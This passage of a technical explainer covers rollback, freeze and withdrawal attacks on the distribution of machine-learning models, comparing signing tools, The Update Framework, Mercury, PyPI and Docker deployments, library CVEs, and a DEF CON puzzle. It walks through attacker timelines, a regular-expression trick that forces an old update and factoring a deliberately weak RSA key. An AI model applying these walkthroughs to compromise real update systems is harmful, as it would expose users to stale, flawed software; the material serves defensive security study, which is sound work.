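Pinning is still good practice because it stops anyone from silently substituting another version and lets the company test each release before adopting it. But a user who pins a version needs another way to learn about repairs and withdrawals. An email list would be enough for a small team if someone reads it. An automatic notice would need the same protection against replay and suppression as the model itself, or an attacker could freeze the notice too.

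Many users are slow to adopt a fix even after it is public. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads of Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, after its developers released version 3.9.0 with critical security fixes. Several versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. The researchers caution that this is not rigorous proof, and they attribute the delay mainly to users wanting to stay compatible with older work. Keras is software, not a model, but model users have the same reason to stay with a version that works.

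### Research on the gap

In a replay test, Dhekne gave Modelstamp an older file with its original record, which still carried a valid authentication tag, and Modelstamp accepted the pair. All eight of her tests used simple Python objects instead of trained models, because they concerned the tool's checks and not a model's behaviour.

The tool rejected four of the eight attacks, including altered files and records signed with an untrusted key, and accepted the other four. All the results matched her predictions. She wrote both the tool and the tests, and she stresses that the agreement shows the tool works as designed but does not measure how well it would resist real attacks.

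Modelstamp's record includes the time it was created, but the tool has nothing to compare that time with. Dhekne lists several things that could provide a comparison, such as a trusted record of the current version, a counter that only goes up or an external log, but her current design includes none of them.

An old file might still trigger a warning by accident. Modelstamp compares the software installed when the model was saved with the software installed now. If the user has updated a relevant library since, the tool reports the difference but by default still loads the model. Modelstamp tracks only a handful of libraries for conventional machine learning, so this would not help with the language model in the example.

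Modelstamp could also support a crude form of withdrawal, though Dhekne does not propose it. Recipients can keep a list of trusted keys, and the tool rejects any record whose key is not on the list. A team that used a separate key for every release could withdraw a release by removing its key, but it would have to do this on every recipient's list.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses a different weakness, the time it takes to check a model. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, can take up to 26 seconds on a CPU, which discourages people from checking a model each time they use it. Sentry hashes the model on the GPU as it loads, and on the models they tested it was up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline.

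The attacker in the Sentry paper can intercept a download, alter files on the user's machine or take over the hub. Any of these positions would also allow a rollback, but this attacker wants to plant a tampered model or dataset, and the paper does not discuss old releases, replay or revocation. Sentry adopts Sigstore's signature format and would accept version 1.1 every time it loaded. Its speed could still be useful, because a tool that checks signatures at every load could also check whether the release is current. It would need a reliable source for that information outside the signed files.

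Digregorio and colleagues also studied loading, but focused on malicious files that take control of the user's computer. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, a library for saving models. With Hugging Face's permission, they then uploaded files that exploited these vulnerabilities to test the hub's upload scanners. Hugging Face labelled two of the six files "Safe", because none of its scanners supported the Skops format.

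Even if the scanners worked perfectly, they would label version 1.1 of the example model "Safe", because it contains no malicious code and the scanners do not test how a language model responds to dangerous requests or compare its version with the latest one. Users may still take the label as a broader assurance. Of 53 people in the researchers' survey who had loaded or shared models, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. The survey was small, and the question did not concern the age of models.

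The table below summarises how the tools and hubs behave with their ordinary settings once the publisher has released version 1.2.

| Tool or hub | Detects rollback? | Detects freeze? | Detects withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| model-signing library (OMS) | No | No | No |
| Sigstore's Kubernetes operator | Only if the required identity includes the new release's tag | No | No |
| Hugging Face, by branch name | No | No; loads the cached copy if the hub is unreachable | No |
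| Hugging Face, by commit hash | Partly; requests a fixed version but does not recompute the hash | No | Only as a failed download, if the publisher has deleted the release |
| Container registry, by tag | No | No | Only as a failed download, if the publisher has deleted the release |
| Container registry, by digest | Yes, if the user already has the digest of 1.2 | No | Only as a failed download, if the publisher has deleted the release |
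| Hugging Face's file scanners | No | No | No |
| Modelstamp | No | No | Only if the team removes the release's own key |
| Sentry | No | No | No |

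## How does The Update Framework detect old or withheld releases?

A client can recognise an old release only by comparing it with a recent statement from the publisher. The Update Framework (TUF) supplies such statements as small signed files, each with a version number and an expiry date. It adds signed information about the repository as a whole, which the client checks before downloading anything large. According to its specification, work on TUF began in late 2009 and drew on Cappos and Samuel's research on Linux package managers and on Thandy, the updater for the Tor anonymity network.

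Suppose the publisher of the example model had run a TUF repository since January and had packed each release into a single archive.

### Four roles and four files

TUF divides authority over the repository among four roles, each a set of one or more keys authorized to sign one kind of file.

The root file lists the public keys of all four roles. The targets file lists the length and hash of each file that users may download, here the model archives. The snapshot file lists the current version number of the targets file. The timestamp file gives the version number and hash of the current snapshot file.

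A repository can have more than one targets file, because the targets role can delegate part of its authority. The publisher could let the safety filter team sign a separate targets file that covers only the filter. The snapshot would then list the current version numbers of both targets files.

The lifetimes in the table come from The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An online key sits on a server that signs automatically. An offline key stays off the network, and a person has to fetch it to sign anything.

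| Role | What its keys sign | Usual lifetime of the file | Key storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys of every role | 1 year | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and lengths of the files on offer | 1 year | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all targets files | 1 day | Usually online |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | 1 day | Online |

A short-lived file must be signed often, which in practice requires an online key, and an attacker who breaks into the server can use any online key on it. TUF therefore gives the timestamp key very little power. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp file also has to be small because clients download it at every check. The snapshot, by contrast, grows with the number of targets files.

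TUF's documents differ slightly on whether to keep the snapshot key offline. The specification recommends keeping every key offline except those for the timestamp and an optional list of mirrors. The *Frequently Asked Questions* allows an online snapshot key so that a busy repository can publish continuously. A model publisher with three releases in six months could keep the snapshot key offline, but somebody would have to sign a new snapshot by hand before the old one expired, so each snapshot would need to last much longer than a day.

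### What the client checks

The client checks the files in order, from the root file down to the model. If a file fails, the client discards it, stops the update and reports the failure.

1. The client records the time and uses it for every expiry check in this update, so that a slow update does not fail halfway through.
2. The client loads the root file that came with its software and asks the repository for the next one by number, until there are no more. Each new root file must carry enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones, which prevents an attacker from substituting other keys. The last root file must not have expired. An attacker who withholds newer root files therefore fails once the old one expires.
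3. The client downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature. If its version number is lower than that of the stored timestamp, the client reports a possible rollback. If the file has expired, the client reports a possible freeze.
4. The client downloads the snapshot file, which must match the hash and version number in the timestamp. It checks the signature and the expiry date. No targets file may have a lower number than in the client's stored snapshot, and none may have disappeared from the list. These checks stop rollbacks of individual targets files.
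5. The client downloads the targets file. Its number must match the one in the snapshot, and so must its hash if the snapshot gives one. This stops mix-and-match attacks. The client also checks the signature and the expiry date.
6. The client looks up the model archive in the targets file. If there is no entry, it reports that no such file exists. Otherwise it downloads no more than the listed length and compares the hash, which catches a substituted archive.

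Only then does the client hand the archive to the program that asked for it.

In the earlier mix-and-match example, the attacker's mirror supplied the new weights with the old safety filter. If both came from the same TUF repository, the June snapshot would list the new version number for the filter's targets file, and the client would reject the March version. TUF doesn't protect against this across repositories, since each has its own keys and snapshot. If the filter came from another company's repository, the program using the model would have to check that the weights and filter belonged together.

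### The withdrawal, hour by hour

Suppose the publisher's server signs a new snapshot and timestamp at 08:00 every day and whenever something changes. Both files expire after 24 hours. Targets file 2, which the publisher signed on 10 March, lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the model.

- At 08:00 on 12 May, the server signs timestamp 140, which points to snapshot 140, which in turn lists targets file 2. Timestamp 140 expires at 08:00 on 13 May.
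- At 13:00 the publisher withdraws version 1.1. An employee fetches the offline targets key and signs targets file 3, which lists only version 1.0. The server signs snapshot 141 and timestamp 141.
- At 13:10 a company that has never used the repository asks a mirror for version 1.1. The attacker who runs the mirror returns timestamp 140 with the files that belong to it. Every signature is valid and nothing has expired, so the company installs 1.1.
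- At 07:59 the next morning, the same replay still works.
- At 08:00 timestamp 140 expires. Clients that receive it reject it and report a possible freeze attack.

The attacker can hide the withdrawal for 19 hours. If the model had only a plain signature, the replay would work indefinitely. The attacker cannot change the timestamp's expiry date without invalidating the timestamp's signature. Passing on a newer timestamp does not help either, because every newer timestamp leads to targets file 3 or a later version.

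After 19 hours, a client that checks the mirror gets an error indicating that it may be missing something. The error doesn't show that the publisher has withdrawn version 1.1, because the attacker can still hold back timestamp 141. Somebody has to notice the error and look elsewhere for news from the publisher.

### The bound and the clock

Let *L* be the lifetime of a timestamp, and let *a* be the age of the newest timestamp when the publisher withdraws a release. An attacker can replay that timestamp for

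*L* − *a*

hours after the withdrawal. In the example this is 24 − 5 = 19. In the worst case the server signed a timestamp moments before the withdrawal, and the attacker gets the full 24 hours.

This assumes that the client's clock is right. If the clock runs *d* hours slow, the attacker gains *d* more hours. The time between the client's checks also matters. A client that checks every *P* hours might accept the old timestamp a minute before it expires and not ask again until the next check. The operator may then have to wait up to

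*L* − *a* + *d* + *P*

hours for a warning. For the company from the earlier example, whose script runs every Monday, this comes to 19 + 168 = 187 hours with a correct clock, or nearly eight days. A short timestamp lifetime therefore does little for clients that seldom check.

An attacker who controls the client's clock can remove the limit by setting the clock back to 12 May each time. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) warn in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, the paper that introduced TUF, that a computer may be open to this attack if it gets the time from a server over an insecure connection. Conversely, if the company's clock were 25 hours ahead, every genuine timestamp would look expired.

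TUF's specification lists wrong clocks as an open question and suggests that applications might need a mode for users whose clocks are known to be wrong. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a plan for adding TUF to Python's public package repository, sets the one-day lifetime partly to allow for such clocks.

A client that follows the order of the checks literally can also miss a freeze. Suppose a client accepted timestamp 140 on the morning of 12 May and the attacker sends it again a week later. Its number equals the stored one, so under the specification the client ends the update without an error. The rule exists because an unchanged timestamp is normal between two signings. But this step comes before the expiry check, so the client could receive timestamp 140 for months without raising an alarm. The specification also forbids clients to trust an expired file, so a client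 should check the expiry date on its stored timestamp as well as on the new one. Without that check, the 19-hour limit does not hold for clients that already have the old timestamp, which are the most exposed to a freeze.

### How the version number stops a rollback

If clients checked only expiry, the attacker would have a day to roll them back. Suppose a second company contacts the publisher's server at 14:00 on 12 May and receives timestamp 141. At 15:00 it contacts the attacker's mirror, which offers timestamp 140. That timestamp is still valid for another 17 hours, but the client rejects it because 140 is lower than 141, and reports a possible rollback.

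By July the publisher has released version 1.2, and targets file 4 lists versions 1.0 and 1.2. On 10 July the company updates normally and stores timestamp 201. The next day it asks the attacker's mirror for version 1.2, and the attacker tries to supply 1.1 instead.

If the attacker put the old archive in a file labelled 1.2, as in the earlier rollback, the archive's hash would not match the one in targets file 4. The attacker could send a complete set of genuine files from 15 April, but its timestamp would be number 113. Sending the current timestamp and snapshot with the old targets file would also fail, because the snapshot lists targets file number 4 and the old file is number 2. The attacker can still refuse to answer, but the client will notice.

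These numbers count the publisher's statements, not its models. After the withdrawal in May, the publisher wanted users to go back from version 1.1 to 1.0. Targets file 3 lists the older model, but clients accept the file because its own number is higher. A client that rejected any model older than the one it had would have blocked the return to 1.0.

TUF does not choose a model for the user. If the publisher released version 1.2 but left 1.1 in the targets file, a user who asked for 1.1 would receive it and every check would pass. The publisher can attach extra information to each entry, such as a version number, which TUF passes on without interpreting. The user's program can then use that information to pick the newest version.

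### What a first-time client gains

A client that has never contacted the repository has no stored timestamp version to compare against, but it can still check expiry. The user who received version 1.1 from a mirror in July would now get an error, because every timestamp that leads to 1.1 expired in May. TUF limits a rollback for this user to at most a day, where previously there was no limit.

A first-time client is unprotected during that day, as the company that requested the model at 13:10 on 12 May found. The same applies to each new copy of the Kubernetes services described earlier, unless the copies share the last accepted metadata.

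In *Mercury*, Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017) recommend shipping a recent snapshot with the client software. A new client can then reject any targets file with a lower version number than the one in that snapshot, but it has no version numbers to compare for releases made after the software was built. Their design, which TUF has adopted, also lets a repository distribute version numbers using less bandwidth.

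A first-time client also needs a genuine root file. TUF assumes that this file arrives safely with the software and does not secure the first installation. If an attacker supplies both the software and the root file, the client will verify everything against the attacker's keys. An old root file is less of a problem, because the client initially ignores its expiry date and fetches the newer root files before relying on them.

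### Signing thresholds

Each role has a threshold, the number of its keys that must sign a file before clients accept it. RSTUF's *Signing Keys*, part of the documentation for a service that runs TUF repositories, gives the example of an organisation with five root keys and a threshold of two. A thief with one stolen key cannot produce a root file that clients will accept. The organisation can lose three keys and still sign with the other two. Clients count each key only once, so the thief cannot reach the threshold by signing twice.

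Suppose each of the five keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least two is then about 0.1%, a tenth of the risk with a single key. These figures are only an illustration and depend heavily on independence. Samuel and colleagues point out that a small organisation that stores many keys together has roughly the security of one key. They recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles, even if this means only two keys that must both sign. They think a single key is enough for the timestamp role and usually for the snapshot role.

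### What a thief can do with each key

Samuel and colleagues also worked out what an attacker gains by stealing enough keys to meet the threshold for one or more roles, assuming the attacker can answer clients' requests. They call the snapshot the "release" file.

| Stolen keys | Can the attacker supply a malicious file? | How long can a freeze last? | Can the attacker mix files from different dates? |
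|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No gain | No |
| Targets | No | No gain | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | No limit | Yes |

A short snapshot lifetime limits the damage from a stolen timestamp key. Suppose a thief steals only that key on 12 May. The thief can sign new timestamps with any expiry date, but each must point to a genuine snapshot. Snapshot 140 expires at 08:00 on 13 May, so the thief can hide the withdrawal for 19 hours, the same as an attacker without any key. If the publisher's snapshots lasted a week, the thief could hide it for 163 hours.

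The snapshot key is useless by itself, because clients accept only a snapshot whose hash appears in the timestamp.

A thief who has both the timestamp and snapshot keys can keep issuing fresh files that point to targets file 2, which lists version 1.1 and, with the usual one-year lifetime, does not expire until 10 March of the following year. Clients that have already seen targets file 3 would reject file 2, but the thief could hide the withdrawal from everyone else for about ten months. The two keys are often kept on the same server, so theft of both is more likely than theft of either alone. The 24-hour limit holds if at least one key stays secret.

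The publisher can reduce this risk by shortening the lifetime of the targets file. Samuel and colleagues suggest roughly the expected time until the next release. With a three-month lifetime, targets file 2 would expire on 10 June, and the thief could hide the withdrawal for about four weeks, but an employee would have to fetch the offline key at least four times a year. Samuel and colleagues also advise doing the automatic signing on a machine the public cannot reach and copying the signed files to the public server.

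The advice on separating the two keys is mixed. The *Frequently Asked Questions* recommend different keys, so that the publisher can put them on different servers. Kuppusamy and colleagues consider one shared key reasonable for Python's repository. They see little benefit in separate keys there, because an attacker who broke into the repository would presumably get all the online keys. Separate keys help only if the publisher also keeps them on separate machines.

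The entry for the targets key needs a qualification. When Samuel and colleagues wrote, the snapshot listed the hash of every targets file, so a thief with only the targets key could not get a forged one accepted. The current specification makes these hashes optional, mainly because they take up a lot of space in repositories with tens of thousands of projects. If the snapshot lists only version numbers, a thief who has the targets key and runs a mirror can sign a forged targets file with the same version number, and the client will accept it. The *Mercury* paper describes this attack and recommends including the hashes where it is a concern. The model publisher has only one or two targets files, so it has no good reason to leave the hashes out.

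An attacker who steals the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys can offer clients any file. If the publisher signs its models with different keys, a client that also checks the model's own signature will still reject a forged model, but it would accept version 1.1, because the publisher signed that release.

### Replacing keys and resetting the numbers

To replace a stolen key, the publisher signs a new root file that lists a new key. When root keys change, the new file needs signatures from both the old and new sets of keys. If root file 1 has a threshold of two and root file 2 has a threshold of three, file 2 needs signatures from at least two of the keys in file 1 and at least three of the keys in file 2. Clients that trust the old keys can then accept the new ones without a new copy of the software.

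The publisher must keep every root file it has issued, because a client that has been switched off for years starts with its old root file and works through the later ones in order. If a thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold, the thief can sign new root files too, so this procedure no longer helps. The publisher then has to deliver a new root file some other way, for example with a new version of the client software.

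New keys also let clients recover from a fast-forward attack, which leaves them with an inflated version number. The publisher replaces the timestamp key in a new root file. When a client sees this change, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot, including the inflated number, and then accepts the publisher's next timestamp.

Deleting the stored files also erases the client's record of the newest version it has seen. The client still rejects old timestamps, because they were signed with the old key, which the new root file no longer lists. If the thief also changed files on the server, Kuppusamy and colleagues advise in the *Mercury* paper that administrators first restore the repository from an offline backup made before the break-in. They regard fast-forward attacks as less serious than rollbacks, since an attacker could block updates anyway by not responding.

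A key replacement works only if clients receive the new root file. Suppose the publisher signed root file 1 on 5 January, discovers on 20 May that the timestamp and snapshot keys were stolen, and issues root file 2 that day. If a client uses only the attacker's mirror, which does not pass on the new file, it keeps accepting the stolen keys until root file 1 expires the following January. If the publisher never notices the theft, the attacker can pass on the routine renewal of the root file in January, and the freeze lasts until the targets file expires in March.

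One argument against very long lifetimes for root files is that a thief can withhold the replacement of a stolen key until the old file expires. If a publisher chooses a five-year lifetime, the thief may have up to five years to do this. Samuel and colleagues consider several years reasonable for some projects because of two valid concerns. Frequent use exposes the root keys to theft, and a client that has been offline for a long time would otherwise hold an expired file.

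### Expired metadata and outages

When metadata has expired, the client must discard it, stop the update and report a possible freeze attack. TUF's specification leaves the next step to the program that uses TUF. A chatbot company, for example, could keep running the installed model and alert an engineer, or it could shut the chatbot down. The specification does require that the client be able to retry the update later.

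A client cannot distinguish an attacker replaying old files from a publisher that has failed to sign new ones. Suppose the publisher's signing server signs a timestamp at 08:00 on Friday that expires at 08:00 on Saturday, and then the server breaks down. If nobody repairs it until 09:00 on Monday, no client can complete an update for 49 hours, and those that try will report a possible attack.

The publisher in the example signs a timestamp every 24 hours, and each one lasts 24 hours, so staff have no time to fix a missed signing before the current timestamp expires. If the server signed every six hours and kept the 24-hour lifetime, they would have 18 hours. An attacker could still withhold a release for at most 24 hours, because that limit depends only on the lifetime.

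The timestamp's lifetime must also allow for the delay at honest mirrors. A mirror that copies the repository once a day may pick up a timestamp shortly before it expires and keep serving it for most of a day afterward. Samuel and colleagues conclude that with daily copying the lifetime cannot be shorter than one to two days. A two-day lifetime would let an attacker hide the withdrawal for 43 hours instead of 19.

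The *Mercury* paper suggests that administrators also sign a snapshot with an offline key every month. Clients would reject any later snapshot with lower version numbers, even if an attacker had stolen the online keys. The container service Docker and the hosting platform Flynn did not adopt this feature. Kuppusamy and colleagues report that operators thought the extra offline keys were too much work, and worried that if an administrator forgot to sign, users would wrongly conclude that an attack was under way.

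Repeated false alarms could also teach users to ignore real ones. The plan for Python's repository includes an option that lets users turn off verification if unforeseen problems stop them from installing software. Its name is deliberately long and contains the word "unsafely". An attacker who blocks updates for long enough may persuade some users to turn verification off.

A client using TUF should be able to recognise that it may be missing something, but TUF does not promise that a client under attack can update. To distinguish an outage from an attack, the operator needs a second source of information. Samuel and colleagues suggest sending the timestamp over an encrypted, authenticated connection, which takes little bandwidth because the file is small. If an expired timestamp arrives over such a connection from the publisher's server, a broken signing job is a more likely explanation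 than an attack, unless an attacker has taken over that server. If a mirror supplies an expired timestamp while the publisher's server has a current one, the operator should stop using the mirror.

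## How well have these defences worked in package repositories?

The publisher in the example has three releases and one or two targets files. Public package repositories hold tens of thousands of projects, and at that size the original TUF design used too much bandwidth to be practical. Kuppusamy and colleagues designed Mercury to use less, and tested it with data from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software.

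### Why many projects made TUF expensive

A package manager records which version of each program it has installed, so it can refuse an older one. It has no such record for the thousands of programs the user has never installed. An attacker who breaks into the repository can therefore offer an old, flawed release to someone installing a program for the first time. To prevent this, the original TUF client kept the latest targets file of every project in the repository.

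The client had to download all these files because the snapshot listed only their hashes. A new hash shows that a project's targets file has changed, but not whether the replacement is older or newer. The version number was inside the file, which the project's developers signed with their own keys. Whenever a project issued a release, every client had to fetch that project's targets file at the next update just to read the number.

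Mercury's snapshot lists version numbers instead of hashes. The client checks that no number has fallen since its last visit, then downloads a targets file only for the project the user wants. It can also save bandwidth by downloading only the differences between its stored list and the new one.

To estimate the savings, the researchers used a month of PyPI's download records from spring 2014, covering about 70 million requests from 1.2 million network addresses. PyPI then had about 59,000 projects, and the average download was 660 KB. They rebuilt the metadata PyPI would have issued each time a project changed, which happened about every four minutes. The table shows how much metadata one user would have downloaded under each design, with that amount as a percentage of the average download in brackets.

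| Design | New user | Returning after a month | Returning after a break-in at the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary package signing | 0.6 KB (0.1%) | 0.02 KB (0.003%) | No recovery procedure |
| Mercury | 319 KB (48%) | 23 KB (3.5%) | 320 KB (48%) |
| Mercury with hashes added | 2.4 MB (360%) | 156 KB (24%) | 2.4 MB (361%) |
| TUF with separate version files | 7.6 MB (1,152%) | 1.1 MB (171%) | 2.3 MB (350%) |
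| Original TUF | 20 MB (3,092%) | 2.1 MB (320%) | 2.3 MB (350%) |

Ordinary signing adds almost nothing to downloads but leaves programs the user has not yet installed open to rollback. For comparison, the researchers invented a variant in which each developer also signs a separate, tiny file containing only a version number. This variant still requires large downloads because a new client needs nearly 60,000 signatures, which don't compress.

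The new-user figures matter because automated test systems often start from an empty machine and download everything again. If every address in the records had belonged to a new user, PyPI would have sent 0.4 TB of metadata with Mercury or 23.9 TB with the original TUF, alongside 2.2 TB of packages. These figures are calculated from past downloads, since PyPI was not running either system.

Mercury's download overhead for a new user still grows with the number of projects. Kuppusamy and colleagues estimate that it would exceed the size of an average package at about 256,000 projects. But their table suggests a lower figure of about 124,000, assuming proportional growth from 48% of a package at 59,000 projects.

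### Moving trust to the repository

Mercury saves bandwidth by having the repository sign a list of version numbers, which developers used to sign themselves. They kept their keys off the server, so an intruder could not alter the signed numbers. The repository's key is online, so an intruder can use it to alter the list.

The intruder still cannot forge a project's targets file without the developers' keys, or roll a client back to a state older than the one it saw on its last visit. The intruder can roll back releases issued since that visit, as in the original design.

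The intruder can also inflate the version numbers in a fast-forward attack. The administrators recover with the backup and key replacement described earlier, and every client must then download a complete new list. The original design did not need to reset the version numbers, because a break-in did not expose the developers' keys. Kuppusamy and colleagues accepted a more complicated recovery from a rare break-in so that routine updates would use much less bandwidth.

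If clients discarded a deleted project's version number, an intruder could delete a project, restore it and offer an old release as if it were new. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore advise repositories to keep deleted projects on the list, as Docker and Flynn did.

### PyPI: approved but unfinished

The effort to bring TUF to PyPI has lasted more than a decade. In January 2013 an attack destroyed the data on two Python wikis. PyPI was unaffected, but a test that September showed that pip, Python's standard installer, was open to replay and freeze attacks. The same month, Kuppusamy and colleagues wrote *PEP 458*, a Python Enhancement Proposal. Under their plan, PyPI would sign the metadata automatically and pip's developers would add the checks, so developers who upload packages would not have to do anything.

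The plan went on hold in early 2019 because it had no funding. The Python Software Foundation then found the money, and the plan was approved by mid-2020, according to Python's page on a companion proposal, *PEP 480*.

Implementing PEP 458 proved difficult. The implementers' post *PEP 458 current status and next steps (feedback requested)* describes two years of work and asks how to make the changes easier to review. In a later post, de Araujo, Lock and Pühringer reported that they had halved the code in their proposed change and reduced the design to one offline role, with a single online key for all the others. They still considered it a drastic change to Warehouse, the software that runs PyPI, and a burden for the volunteers and staff who would review and maintain it.

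They therefore moved the work into a separate program, the Repository Service for TUF (RSTUF), which Warehouse can notify whenever somebody uploads a package. *Repository Service for TUF Documentation* explains that they did this because building TUF deep into an existing platform is complex and fragile. By May 2025 RSTUF had become an incubating project at the Open Source Security Foundation, according to an interview with its maintainer, Kairo de Araujo (Open Source Security, 2025).

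PyPI itself has moved more slowly. *It’s happening* (2024), a EuroPython talk description, reported in July 2024 that PEP 458 had not yet reached production. RSTUF had its first stable release by the end of August 2025. In February 2026, Python's website still listed PEP 458 as "Accepted", meaning approved but not yet complete.

The first stage would protect users against malicious mirrors and against attacks on the network that delivers PyPI's files. It would not protect them against an attacker who broke into PyPI and used its online keys, because PyPI would sign the packages itself. *PEP 480* would protect users in that case too, by letting developers sign their own packages. It was discussed from 2014 to 2018 and then set aside until *PEP 458* had approval.

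In the online discussion of Kuppusamy and colleagues' plan, a member of Python's security response team questioned its priority. This person knew of nobody who had corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way that TUF would detect, whereas people uploaded malicious packages every day, which TUF would treat as legitimate.

This is a good reason to work on malicious uploads first. It is weaker evidence that replay attacks do not happen, since victims may never notice them. But PyPI had also stopped supporting its official mirrors, and a mirror is where the researchers in the 2008 Linux study could have attacked from.

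### Docker Content Trust: deployed but little used

Docker put TUF into production in 2015 with Docker Content Trust, which used a TUF server called Notary. Publishers could sign the tags on their images, which are packaged programs, and users could choose to accept only signed tags. Unsigned tags were then invisible to those users, according to Docker's manual.

Publishers and users both had to opt in, so an ordinary download never contacted Notary. A publisher could also upload a new unsigned image under the tag "latest" while the signed "latest" still pointed to an earlier one. Users who had turned on verification then got the older image, while everyone else got the newer one. With TUF, users could verify what the publisher had last signed, but could not tell that the publisher had stopped signing.

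In July 2025 Docker reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub, its public registry, used Docker Content Trust. Use had already fallen by then, so the figure doesn't show how widely the feature was used at its peak. Docker began withdrawing it with its own official images.

In 2026 Docker announced that it would retire the whole service. It scheduled four-hour interruptions for July and August to expose any systems that still relied on it, and plans to shut the service down on 8 December 2026. Docker points out that nobody maintains the original Notary software any more and that Microsoft and Harbor, a registry project, have also moved away from it. Newer tools store signatures beside the image, so registries do not have to run a separate service. These reasons concern upkeep and convenience, and Docker does not report that TUF's checks failed.

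Docker recommends replacing Content Trust with Sigstore's Cosign or the Notary Project's Notation, both of which prove who signed an image. It also advises users to pin images by digest, which fixes the contents. Neither signing nor pinning reveals when a tag has gone back to an older image with a valid signature, so users who move to the new tools will need another way to detect old images. Docker acknowledges that turning off Content Trust removes verification of tags, but its migration guide does not discuss rollback or freeze attacks.

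### Debian and Sigstore: one project at both ends

Debian and Sigstore had an easier task, because each project both publishes the metadata and writes the software that checks it.

To introduce expiry dates, Debian only had to add one line to a file it already signed, re-sign that file regularly and change apt. Package developers did not have to sign anything extra, and users did not have to turn anything on. The change still took nearly three years to complete.

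Debian's solution is also simpler than TUF. It has no separate timestamp role, so whoever holds the key that signs the package list can also extend the list's expiry date.

Sigstore uses TUF only to distribute a list of its own keys and certificates. The list is short and has one publisher, so Sigstore avoids the overhead measured in the Mercury paper. Sigstore's client software fetches and checks the list, and people who sign or verify models do not have to manage TUF keys. A user who verifies a model with Sigstore may therefore already be running a TUF client.

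### Faults in the client software

TUF also depends on programmers implementing its checks correctly. Kuppusamy and colleagues mention in *PEP 458* that independent reviewers had audited the TUF specification three times. A library can still depart from it, however.

In May 2022 the US government's National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2022-29173 Detail*, which describes two faults in go-tuf, a TUF library written in Go. With the first fault, the company that had stored timestamp 141 would have accepted timestamp 140 from the attacker's mirror. The faulty client ignored the stored file and compared 140 with zero, the program's default value. Every version number is higher than zero, so the check always passed.

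In the earlier formula, go-tuf set *s* to zero at every update, which left regular clients in the same position as first-time clients. The entry lists no fault in the expiry checks, so an attacker who controlled only a mirror could have used timestamp 140 until it expired. An attacker who had also stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys could have continued for much longer.

The second fault was that the library saved new timestamp and snapshot files as trusted before checking the version numbers of the files they pointed to. If that check failed, the bad file stayed in storage. Reading the stored file at the next update would therefore not have been enough to fix the first fault, because the comparison might have used a file the client should have discarded.

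Ordinary use would not have revealed either problem, because genuine updates have rising version numbers and pass whether or not the check works. To test the check, a programmer has to offer the client an older file. Version 0.3.0 of the library fixed both faults, which the US standards agency NIST rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

Similar mistakes have appeared elsewhere. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disclosed four flaws in tough, a TUF library written in Rust (AWS, 2025). In one, the client correctly rejected an old timestamp but saved it anyway, so it could later refuse valid updates.

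Another flaw affected delegated targets files, such as the one signed by the example publisher's safety filter team. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-2887* (2025), tough checked that the version number of the main targets file had not fallen but did not do the same for delegated files. A mirror alone would have had trouble exploiting this, because the numbers never fall in genuine snapshots and the client still checked the timestamp. The stored numbers matter most against a thief with the timestamp and snapshot keys, who could have signed a new snapshot that listed the March version of the filter.

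Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for github.com/theupdateframework/go-tuf/v2 in go* lists further flaws in the second version of go-tuf. In one, the library did not properly check how many signatures a delegated file needed.

### The DEF CON challenge

A program can use a sound TUF library and still install an old release. Red Balloon Security, an embedded-device security company, built two puzzles around this for the Car Hacking Village at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacking conference. Competitors had to make a communications unit from a Rivian car install old software. The company's *Hacking Secure Software Update Systems* explains the solutions.

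In the first puzzle, the signed targets file listed versions 0.2.0, 0.3.0 and 0.4.0 of an update. The program asked the user which type of update to install and promised to fetch the latest version. It then did the following:

1. It searched the list of files for names that matched the user's answer.
2. It sorted the matches by version and chose the last.
3. It asked the TUF library to download and verify that file.

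The fault was in the first step, where the program treated the answer as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different names. A competitor could enter a pattern that matched only version 0.3.0, which made 0.3.0 the latest match. The program's author had tried to prevent this by banning full stops from the answer, but a pattern can match a full stop without containing one, for example by matching any character except the letter "a".

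The TUF library checked the file and correctly approved it, because version 0.3.0 was still in the signed list. The program was supposed to install the latest version, but the error occurred before TUF was involved.

The published code has two other weaknesses that the intended solution does not use. The program read its first list of files from the server without checking the signature. A malicious mirror could have deleted version 0.4.0 from that list to make the program choose 0.3.0 without any trick from the user. The program also compared version numbers as text, so it would have ranked 0.10.0 below 0.9.0 and installed the older release even without an attack. A safer program would take the list from the verified metadata and compare the parts of each version as numbers. The publisher could also remove old releases from the targets file, as the example publisher did with version 1.1.

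In the second puzzle, competitors needed an old copy of version 0.2.0 that the signed list no longer included. The client would accept it only if they signed a new targets file, snapshot and timestamp. All three roles used the same RSA key, which Red Balloon had deliberately made weak.

An RSA public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. This is impractical if the primes are large and well chosen, but Red Balloon picked two that were close together. Fermat's method exploits this by looking for whole numbers *a* and *b* such that

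*n* = *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*).

For example, if *n* = 11,413, its square root is about 106.8, so the search starts at *a* = 107. Since 107² − 11,413 = 36 = 6², the first attempt gives *b* = 6 and the primes 101 and 113. The search is still quick with much larger primes if they are close enough together.

Once competitors had the private key, they could sign all three files and serve the old program from their own computer. Separate keys would have forced them to break each one, but this would have helped little if Red Balloon had made the others equally weak.

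## Could timestamped metadata work for model hubs?

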